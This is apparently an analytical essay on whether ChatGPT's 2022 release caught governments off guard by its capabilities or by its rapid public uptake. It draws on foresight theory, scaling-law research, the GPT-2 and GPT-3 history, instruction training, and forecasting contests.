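# Whether ChatGPT Surprised Governments by Its Capabilities or by Its Uptake

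## ChatGPT, government foresight and the two claims

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Users could type a question or an instruction on its website and get back fluent text, such as an essay or a letter, or computer code. Within about a year, governments were treating artificial intelligence (AI) as far more urgent. European Union legislators reworked a draft AI law to cover such programs, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments both announced institutes to test the most advanced systems.

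So much activity in so short a time suggests that the release surprised governments, and there are two rival explanations. One is that officials had not foreseen what the technology could do. The other is that they misjudged how quickly the public would adopt it and how political it would then become. The distinction matters because a government that misjudged the technology needs people who can read research papers and test models, but hiring more engineers would do little for one that misjudged the public.

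### What OpenAI released

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT in a short blog post as a free "research preview". The company wanted users' feedback on its strengths and weaknesses, and offered contest prizes of up to $500 in credits to people who reported problems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* was similarly modest, calling ChatGPT an "early demo" and covering it alongside a sibling model, davinci-003.

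ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program trained to predict text. During training, the program receives passages from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. A correction procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next word would have received a slightly higher probability. Engineers repeat this over billions of passages. To produce text, the trained program picks a likely next word after whatever the user has typed, adds it, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Nobody writes grammar or facts into the program, but predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook is easier with some grasp of chemistry, and a large enough model acquires some. Business Standard's *OpenAI announces dialogue-based AI chat interface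 based on GPT-3 'ChatGPT'* described GPT-3, the earlier OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's family of models, as a neural network trained on internet data "to generate any type of text".

A model in this raw state continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given a request for a recipe, it may produce a list of similar requests, because such lists also appear on the internet. OpenAI therefore trained the model further. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model, and the chatbot learned to imitate these conversations. The trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a separate reward model, which scores a reply by how much people would probably like it. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies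 more likely. OpenAI repeated the process several times. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI had already used it on an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slightly different data collection.

The model that received this further training belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished its main training in early 2022, so much of what surprised people in December had existed inside OpenAI for most of a year. The later training did improve the model, which OpenAI illustrated with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepted the premise and described Columbus as "very excited to be here", while ChatGPT's answer pointed out that he died in 1506 before offering to imagine the visit.

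OpenAI acknowledged the program's faults. ChatGPT sometimes produced plausible nonsense, its answers changed with small changes of wording, it was long-winded, and it usually guessed at the meaning of a vague request instead of asking. An official who read the post the day it came out would have found an incremental product with known defects. Nothing in the post suggested that a great many people were about to use ChatGPT, except a remark that an "accessible interface" would bring in useful feedback.

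### How foresight units work

Governments have foresight units, public bodies that describe possible futures for decision-makers. The OECD, the policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has catalogued these units, and their place in the state varies widely between countries. In Finland, the Prime Minister's Office co-ordinates foresight, an independent fund called Sitra reports to Parliament, and Parliament has its own Committee for the Future. France Stratégie reports to the French prime minister. Britain has a futures team in the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank that also joins discussions across the rest of government.

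Staff at Britain's Government Office for Science, which works under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, described their methods in techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025). They begin with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. They draw on desk research, colleagues in other departments, and experts in industry and universities, and watch whether the signs grow. When a subject looks important enough, the office writes a rapid technology assessment, a short statement of the evidence for the department that has to make a decision.

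Robotics is their worked example. After late 2022 the scanners kept finding reports that new AI methods were about to transform robots. Talk of AI in robotics was nothing new, so they consulted more than 40 experts to separate hype from engineering. They concluded that AI could make robots considerably more adaptable and easier for non-programmers to set up, that this would take more research and better robot data, and that the UK was strong in research but faced obstacles in applying it. A minister can act on findings like these. But the example is limited as evidence of foresight, because the scanners were following a trend that ChatGPT had already made obvious to everyone.

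The harder task is to notice a weak signal, an early and ambiguous sign of a possible change. The term comes from business strategy. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) notes that when crises overtook American companies from the early 1950s onwards, commentators blamed the lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But most of the firms caught by the oil crisis in the 1970s had such systems. The systems evidently did not protect those firms, and a foresight unit would not necessarily have protected a country from surprise in 2022.

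Ansoff measured the strength of a signal by how much its recipient knows. *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, by Mankelwicz and Kitahara, describes his scale. At the lowest level, a manager only senses a threat or an opportunity. At the second, the manager also knows its source. The next levels add knowledge of its nature, size and timing, then of the available responses, and finally a reasonable forecast of the outcome. Signals at the two lowest levels are weak. An official in 2021 who knew that American laboratories were building ever larger language models, but could not say what those models would do or when, had a weak signal in this sense.

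Such an official faces a dilemma that Ansoff described and that Hiltunen (2010) quotes in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*. An organisation that waits until its information is good enough to plan properly will be surprised more and more often, but one that acts on vague information has nothing specific to plan with. Ansoff proposed a graduated response, which starts with small measures and moves to larger commitments as the signal strengthens. For language models, a small measure might have been to have two civil servants test one for a month, or to ask an education ministry what it would do if pupils could get their essays written for free.

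Hiltunen finds Ansoff's matrix of signals and responses hard to use because the strength of a signal is hard to label, and reports Nikander's complaint that Ansoff gave no research basis for it. Rossel makes a more fundamental objection, that talk of signals implies something is sending messages for an organisation to decode, when the organisation has to decide for itself which pieces of information belong together. This objection applies to ChatGPT because the relevant information was spread across computer science papers, product announcements and statistics on internet use, and somebody had to decide to read them together.

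Foresight workers also speak of wild cards, events that seem improbable but would have a large effect if they happened. Hiltunen's thesis includes a 2006 article, *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, which reviews the examples of wild cards in the literature and finds that many were gradual changes people had failed to watch. If language models improved step by step over several years in published work, a government that missed their abilities overlooked a gradual change. A rush of users within days looks more like a wild card, though it too may have had forerunners in other consumer products.

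### Two claims and three kinds of surprise

The capability claim is that governments were unprepared because they had not foreseen what AI systems would be able to do by the end of 2022. The uptake claim is that they were unprepared because they had not foreseen how quickly the public would adopt such systems and how political the subject would become. Rapid adoption and politicization could each happen without the other, so the dispute involves three kinds of surprise.

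*Capability surprise* occurs when a government did not expect AI systems to be able to do what they could do by that date. *Adoption surprise* occurs when it did not expect so many people to use such systems so soon. OpenAI's chief executive said that a million people had tried ChatGPT within five days. *Salience surprise* occurs when it did not expect the subject to become a leading public and political concern so soon. Salience can follow from use, but it can also arise without it. After the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, presidents and parliaments took up the issue of human cloning, although no human had been cloned. A technology can also be widely used without becoming a leading political concern, as happened with spelling correction, which hundreds of millions of people came to rely on.

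All three definitions deliberately use the word "surprise" loosely. AGCI's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises*, the work of a group that studied environmental change, separates a strict sense, in which nobody could have known of the event, from a broad sense, in which the event was knowable but people still didn't expect it. The broad sense leaves room to ask who could have known, while the strict sense would leave little to investigate because nobody can fault a forecaster for missing the unknowable.

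The Government Office for Science also uses "surprise" broadly, without separating the two claims. It counts both a major breakthrough and the rapid adoption of an existing technology as "technology surprise", and its staff wrote that ChatGPT's release and the interest that followed "can reasonably be considered" a case. They did not say which kind. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that partly supports both claims. Its researchers wrote that large language models had interested specialists for years before ChatGPT, and that interest exploded because ChatGPT was the first widely available, intuitive, general-purpose tool of its kind. That favours the uptake claim. They also wrote that many of the previous year's new abilities had come simply from training larger models in the same way on more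 of the same data, that nobody could explain why a large model writes convincing poetry and a smaller one does not, and that nobody could predict what still larger models would do. If that is right, much of the surprise at the models' capabilities was genuine.

Two imagined cases show that one surprise can happen without the other. Suppose first that OpenAI had built the same model but offered it only to approved software developers, who paid by the word and used it through their own code. A defence ministry analyst who obtained access might well be amazed by its abilities, which would be a capability surprise. But pupils would not be handing in its essays, newspapers would have little to report, and ministers would face no questions about it.

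This case is close to what other companies did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback and could search the internet, but had decided not to release it for security reasons. Google's own system, LaMDA, was available only in a test environment.

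Suppose instead that OpenAI had put a chat window in front of a model no better than those of a year or two before, and that the public had still rushed to use it because it was free and easy. An official who had tried the older models would learn nothing new about what AI could do, but could still be astonished by how many people used it, by schools banning it and by a minister demanding an urgent briefing. The official would experience adoption surprise and salience surprise, but no capability surprise.

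ChatGPT's release fell somewhere between the two cases. The underlying model was months old and the training method was not new, which puts it closer to the second case, but the Columbus answers show a real improvement in conversation. Capabilities and uptake were also linked, since a chat window on a much weaker model would probably have held people's interest only briefly. Anyone hoping to foresee the uptake therefore needed some view of the capabilities as well.

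Using an AI system also changes what people believe it can do. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, by Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School, lists among the reasons for inaction on global warming that people resist spending on a problem they have not experienced themselves or seen vividly. A chatbot that drafts a minister's speech in ten seconds is more vivid than a briefing note on language models. Politicians who later recalled being stunned by what AI could do may be describing their reaction accurately, even if their own officials had told them two years earlier. Such recollections are weak evidence for the capability claim, and documents written before the release are much better evidence.

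### Whose surprise

All three definitions refer to what "a government" expected, a simplification that can mislead. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked how the Japanese attack of 1941 could have surprised a country that was reading Japan's secret codes. She found that the relevant information was scattered among several agencies. Some was lost among signals that pointed elsewhere, towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Ordinary bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. Nobody at the centre had put it all together. Her terms for useful and misleading indications, "signals" and "noise", are still in use, and RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises her theory in those words.

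In his foreword to her book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling counted some ordinary failures as part of surprise: contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, procrastination, and decisions that drag on because officials disagree. He added that people tend not to rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, which is usually too late. None of these requires ignorance. An AI adviser and an education ministry may both have read the same article about GPT-3, and each may assume the other is thinking about its effect on essays.

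In Ansoff's model, as Hiltunen summarises it, information must pass through three filters before it affects decisions. The surveillance filter is the choice of what to scan; an office that never looks at machine-learning papers will miss what they report about language models. The mentality filter is the mindset and past experience of the person who receives the information, who may dismiss a text generator as a toy. The power filter is the authority of senior people, who can keep an unfamiliar signal from affecting decisions even after others have understood it. A specialist can therefore know about a development that a minister does not. Finnish researchers have disagreed about whether the same signal can be weak to one actor and strong to another, but this seems unavoidable inside a large government.

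A foresight unit's place in government matters, because a unit can publish an accurate page about language models without any ministry reading it. The OECD reports that, in Finland's experience, foresight works best inside existing structures, and it warns that a single central body with too much control may become slow and lose touch with what each sector is dealing with. Claims that governments were or were not surprised are therefore more useful when they specify which office they mean and what the people in it had read.

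Bazerman and Michael Watkins, a management scholar, coined the term "predictable surprise". In the abstract of Bazerman's climate article, the term covers an event that takes an organisation by surprise although the necessary information "was available". In the body of the article, the leaders must already have been aware of all of that information. The first definition is easy to meet, because published research on language models was available to every government. The second requires evidence that the research had reached somebody in charge.

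### Levels, questions and hindsight

Foresight in a document can be graded on three levels. A development is *written* if the document mentions it, *weighted* if its authors gave it priority or a likelihood, and *acted on* if a decision followed. The scale resembles one that Bazerman and Watkins used to organise chapters of their book on predictable surprises, in which leaders fail at recognition, prioritisation or mobilisation. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, West summarises their argument that preventing such events takes more than better scanning or contingency plans. The scales differ because recognition depends on what a leader is aware of, whereas a development can be written in a document the leader never saw.

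Four questions then settle what any document from before the release is worth as evidence.

1. Does it describe machine-written text or language models? A national AI strategy that deals only with self-driving cars and face recognition contains no foresight of ChatGPT, however excited its tone.
2. Did its authors expect language models to improve with scale? Researchers had measured regularities, called scaling laws, by which a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. An author who knew of them had a reason to expect better models soon, though not a list of what those models would be able to do.
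3. Did its authors foresee ordinary people using such models, and by when? The date matters. An author who expected mass use in 2035 was as wrong about 2022 as one who never raised the subject.
4. Did any decision follow, such as a budget, a rule, a new team or guidance to schools?

If the uptake claim is right, the answers for a document should be yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A document that fails the first question is harder to interpret, because a government that did not foresee the capability could not have foreseen its popularity. Failing to mention the capability therefore counts against a government, but it does not favour the uptake claim over the capability claim. Salience needs separate evidence, from how often politicians and the public raised the subject before and after ChatGPT's release.

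The main danger in judging old papers this way is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. Wohlstetter warned that the signs of danger in 1941 look clear because the disaster has occurred, and that the intelligence picture looks entirely different when a historian reconstructs it as the participants saw it. A horizon scanner in 2021 had to consider a pandemic as well as quantum computers, gene editing, cryptocurrencies and many other technologies whose promoters all expected them to change the world. Anyone who knows about ChatGPT can now search the files for "text generation", find a paragraph, and call it a missed warning.

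Bazerman's account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 lists what the US government knew beforehand: terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, hijackers had tried to turn an airliner into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and official reports had described lax screening at airports. Each item is damning, but Bazerman chose them all with hindsight. He concedes that arguably nobody could have known the details of the plot, and argues instead that the weaknesses in airline security were known and open to attack in several ways. It is fair to apply the same standard to AI. It would have been enough for officials to write that programs able to produce passable prose were coming within a few years, that the public might get hold of them, and that no department had a plan for that, even if nobody predicted a product called ChatGPT in November 2022.

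A search for passages on text generation in scanning reports should include the surrounding pages. If a report gave the subject one paragraph among forty, all of the same length and with the same adjectives, it mentioned text generation without giving it priority, and a minister who read the whole report would have had no reason to pay that paragraph particular attention.

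## Capabilities that were visible before November 2022

From February 2019 onwards, developers described their language models in papers and blog posts that anyone could read, though far fewer people could use the models. Before ChatGPT's release, an official could have studied the published results and, with more effort, tried some of the models.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more. It also made errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of its samples were reasonable, even on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such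 as Brexit.

More importantly, GPT-2 could attempt tasks for which nobody had trained it. It answered questions, summarised articles and translated text, though much worse than specialised programs. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 per cent. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92 per cent. OpenAI expected such results to improve with more computing power and data.

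The announcement listed likely uses, such as writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents", and likely abuses, such as fake news articles and spam. OpenAI also urged governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI systems and to measure progress in their capabilities. A government that had done both from 2019 would have collected evidence on capability and uptake.

OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. MIT Technology Review put that version at 8 per cent of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay did not keep the technology in one company's hands. When it released the full model, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

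From May 2019, people could try GPT-2 without the programming skill needed to run a downloaded model. Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could type a prompt and read GPT-2's continuation, and the software company Hugging Face published a conversational demonstration based on GPT-2. In June OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media, including synthetic text. These web demonstrations appeared three and a half years before ChatGPT and caused nothing like the rush of December 2022. This is some evidence that an easy interface was not enough to attract mass use without a better model, although one developer's demonstration also had much less publicity than an OpenAI product.

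### A formula for improvement

The case for expecting better models became quantitative in January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's prediction error falls as its developers spend more on it. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to the results:

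$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures prediction error. To calculate it, researchers run the model on text that was not in its training data and note the probability it gave to each word fragment that came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

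$C$ is the computing power used in training, in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. $C_c$ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop-days that comes from fitting the curve. Its value depends on details such as how the researchers divide text into fragments. The exponent $\alpha$, about 0.05, determines how quickly the loss falls as $C$ grows. The formula assumes that the developer has plenty of training text and chooses the best model size for that amount of computing power.

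Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. OpenAI described GPT-3 a few months later, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts its training at about 87,000 petaflop-hours, or some 3,600 petaflop-days. The formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for that much computation and about 1.98 for a tenth of it. A model would typically give the right fragment a 17 per cent chance at the first loss and a 14 per cent chance at the second. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power, because $2^{1/0.05}$ is $2^{20}$.

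The regularity has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* includes a literature survey in which nearly all studies that fit this kind of curve find an exponent close to 0.05. OpenAI later predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The curve must flatten eventually because no model can predict every next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a minimum loss to the formula, which it treats as a local fit to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also expected the curve to flatten but saw no sign of it in the range they tested. From early 2020, anyone who read Kaplan and colleagues' paper had good reason to expect that a developer with more money would get a better predictor, and could work out roughly how much better.

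### GPT-3 and its gatekeepers

OpenAI tested the prediction at once. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper tested whether a large enough model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user might type several English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence for the model to translate.

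GPT-3 got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the test sums, found only 17, and concluded that the model could not have memorised more than a trivial fraction of the answers. GPT-3 also scored 65 per cent on multiple-choice analogies from an old American college entrance test, on which applicants had averaged 57 per cent. Readers in the United States correctly distinguished its short news articles from human ones 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. But GPT-3 still did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and no version could spell words backwards.

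All of this was public, but access to the model was restricted. In June 2020 OpenAI offered access through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives text back. Developers had to request access to this private beta (OpenAI 2020), and OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before launch. It treated open-ended applications, in which a user could easily generate large amounts of text on anything, as "especially susceptible to misuse". A web page where anybody could ask GPT-3 for anything would have been close to what OpenAI's rules discouraged.

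Access nevertheless widened steadily. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, together producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Some were conversational, such as a virtual-reality character who could chat with visitors. Many of the developers had no traditional background in AI or software. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up immediately and type requests into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. A ministry in one of those countries could have had someone trying them a year before ChatGPT.

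GPT-3 impressed the specialists who examined it and surprised some of them. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021), written for Stanford University, reports that participants at an expert workshop had not expected such abilities to come from simply adding data and computing power. They listed chatbots and code generation among GPT-3's uses and thought its effect on society was hard to forecast. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a fuller account of the discussion, records that several participants expected the trend to continue in much larger models. Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the effect of scale "surprising behavior".

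### Why the loss did not reveal the abilities

These experts had a scaling law that had worked, but nobody can tell from a loss of 1.76 whether a model can add. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (February 2022) made this the central argument of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper addressed partly to policymakers. They argued that a model's general performance is highly predictable, while its particular abilities are not. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, and five of them had also written the scaling-law paper.

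"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", published in February 2022, gives three examples of abilities that improved abruptly as language models grew. The clearest is arithmetic. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full GPT-3 got 80 per cent. The second is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60. The third is a Google system for writing computer programs. The share of its attempts that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

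The loss can fall smoothly despite these jumps because it is an average over all text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to a seasonal average temperature, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. In a hypothetical case where one word fragment in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 5 to 95 per cent, the average loss falls by only 0.00003. No one would notice that drop on a curve with values near 2, even though the model has learned to add.

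The way a test is scored can exaggerate the jump. Brown and colleagues counted a sum as correct only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently, and its accuracy per digit rises from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent, its score on whole answers rises from under 1 per cent to 8 to 80, which matches the models' scores. So the models' accuracy per digit may have improved more steadily than their scores. To use this, a forecaster would have had to think of testing arithmetic and then measure accuracy per digit in smaller models.

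That second difficulty is more serious because people can ask a language model for anything. AI Dungeon, an OpenAI customer, used GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that the right inputs would make it discuss any subject, which gave them unintended access to the whole model. Ganguli and colleagues also tested a use they opposed, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had designed their model for this, and nobody would have known it could do it without trying. Their largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, and it showed a similar or worse bias against Black defendants.

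The argument gives some support to the capability claim, since even a diligent reader of the research could not have listed what the next model would do. But it applies best to abilities that no existing model had. Earlier models could already write essays, summaries and working code, which made up much of what startled people in December 2022. Lynch's account of the Stanford workshop mentions convincing essays and computer code from GPT-3 almost two years earlier.

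### Better models from the same computing power

In March 2022 it turned out that developers had been spending their budgets badly. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that most of any extra computing power should go into larger models, with only a little more training text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces models as large as GPT-3 to that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked it at DeepMind by training more than 400 models and fitting a formula with separate terms for size and text:

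$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of word fragments in the training text. $E$ is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text. The researchers fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\alpha$ is different from the exponent for computing power.

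The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, times the amount of training text, $D$, so a developer with fixed computing power can increase one only by reducing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use about three times the parameters and three times the text, whereas the earlier advice was 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. They attributed the earlier result partly to training settings that made short training runs look worse than they were, and partly to the use of much smaller models.

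To prove the point, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and about four times as much training text, 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and it averaged 67.5 per cent on the exam that Ganguli and colleagues had used. It was also cheaper to run. An official who judged progress by the number of parameters would have mistaken Chinchilla for a less capable model than Gopher.

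DeepMind published its work on Chinchilla but did not release the model, as was increasingly normal. Ganguli and colleagues found that companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced a burst of models on GPT-3's scale about a year after GPT-3. The largest freely downloadable models had between 6 and 20 billion parameters. A government could see that the technology was spreading, but its own researchers could test the bigger models only through a company's API, if the company offered one.

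### Training on human feedback

Meanwhile, OpenAI worked on a different defect, the tendency of raw models such as GPT-3 to continue a request instead of carrying it out. In January 2022 it announced InstructGPT, which could follow a plain instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, with the kind of training that ChatGPT later received.

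1. Forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts. They had made up most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from users of OpenAI's API. With this set of about 13,000 prompts, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on the rankings. Its scores have to match the contractors' choices: if two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of three points 95 per cent.
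3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it towards the answers that the reward model scored highly, with no human involved. This damaged some of its older skills, such as translation from French, so the team mixed in some ordinary next-word training, which repaired most of the damage.

OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. On tasks where answers should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It still failed to notice false premises in questions. These preferences came mainly from people OpenAI had hired and instructed, though contractors who had produced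 no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT. Versions of it had been in beta on the API for more than a year, according to Analytics India Magazine, when OpenAI made it the default for all its customers (Fortune, 2022). Most of the public never encountered it because, as *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) notes, programmers typically used it to build other products.

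### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same process as InstructGPT. It described only slight differences in the data, mainly the addition of trainers' conversations to the InstructGPT data, which it put in dialogue form. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained on text and computer code written before the last quarter of 2021. AIwire (2022) observed that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5. Customers had been using one model in the series, text-davinci-002, for months without the GPT-3.5 label, so an outsider waiting for GPT-4 would have had little reason to notice an improvement in between.

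Another model in the series, text-davinci-003, was released two days before ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while text-davinci-002 had only been trained to imitate human answers and highly rated model outputs.

| Model | First access | Training after next-word prediction | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | None | Approved developers; from November 2021, any developer in a supported country |
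| InstructGPT | In beta by early 2021, default from January 2022 | Imitation, then rankings and reinforcement | API customers |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Imitation of people and of highly rated samples | API customers |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Imitation, then rankings and reinforcement | API customers |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The same, with conversations added | The public, free |

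The last two rows differ much more in access than in training. Researchers outside OpenAI also played down ChatGPT's technical novelty. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told journalists in January 2023 that its techniques were not particularly innovative, though he thought it was well put together. LeCun worked for a competitor and had long doubted that language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence, but OpenAI's launch post is consistent with his view of the techniques.

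One could object that letting ordinary people give instructions in ordinary words is itself a capability, and one that GPT-3 lacked. GPT-3 might summarise a contract for an engineer who knew how to set up the prompt, but for a headteacher or a minister the ability hardly existed. On this view, a government that did not expect such an easy-to-use program in 2022 was surprised by a capability.

The preference figures partly support the objection. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples, so the training did more than save users the trouble of writing a prompt. ChatGPT also improved on InstructGPT, as the Columbus answers showed, and could handle follow-up questions.

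Other results suggest that feedback training mostly made existing capabilities easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could already summarise code, answer questions about it and work in several languages, but needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests. OpenAI said that the new training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. If officials were concerned about what a determined user, such as a fraudster or a large company, could do with the technology, most of that was possible before the feedback training.

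The objection is right to count the model's behaviour as capability but wrong to count the web page. Following instructions and holding a conversation are properties of a trained model that researchers can measure. Free access for everyone was OpenAI's decision, and it did not change what GPT-3.5 could do. These capabilities had been described in print since early 2022 and were available to any developer with an account. But the way developers used them gave little hint that a chatbot would become so popular. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted API requests by type, 46 per cent were for text generation and only 8 per cent were for chat.

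## What forecasters predicted from those signals

The published scaling results gave governments a reason to expect better language models, but officials also needed to know how much better and how soon. Several groups tried to forecast this before ChatGPT appeared, some of them for money. Their record is relevant to judging governments, because it is hard to blame a ministry for missing what specialists also missed.

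### A contest on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 entrants forecast the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH is a set of competition problems that the model must write answers to, and MMLU is the broad multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla outscored Gopher. Entrants gave probabilities for the possible scores, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their best guesses.

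When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU the forecast was 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent, the score Chinchilla had reached in March. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence intervals. The forecasters came closer on the other two tests, guessing slightly too low on video recognition and slightly too high on images altered to fool the model.

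The forecasters' miss on MATH looks worse than it was because Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3 per cent, came out on 30 June 2022, the closing date. The record until then was about 7 per cent, so a day earlier their forecast would have been too optimistic. Still, they had not expected 52 per cent until 2025, and a single paper raised the record almost to that level.

Hypermind's entrants may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and its software limited how wide a spread they could give. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50 per cent even in 2026.

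After that first round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). He had slightly overestimated MATH and slightly underestimated MMLU, but both results were well within his expected range. The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer and missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla would already give 74.2 per cent, so some of their error came from ignoring published results.

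### The dates researchers gave

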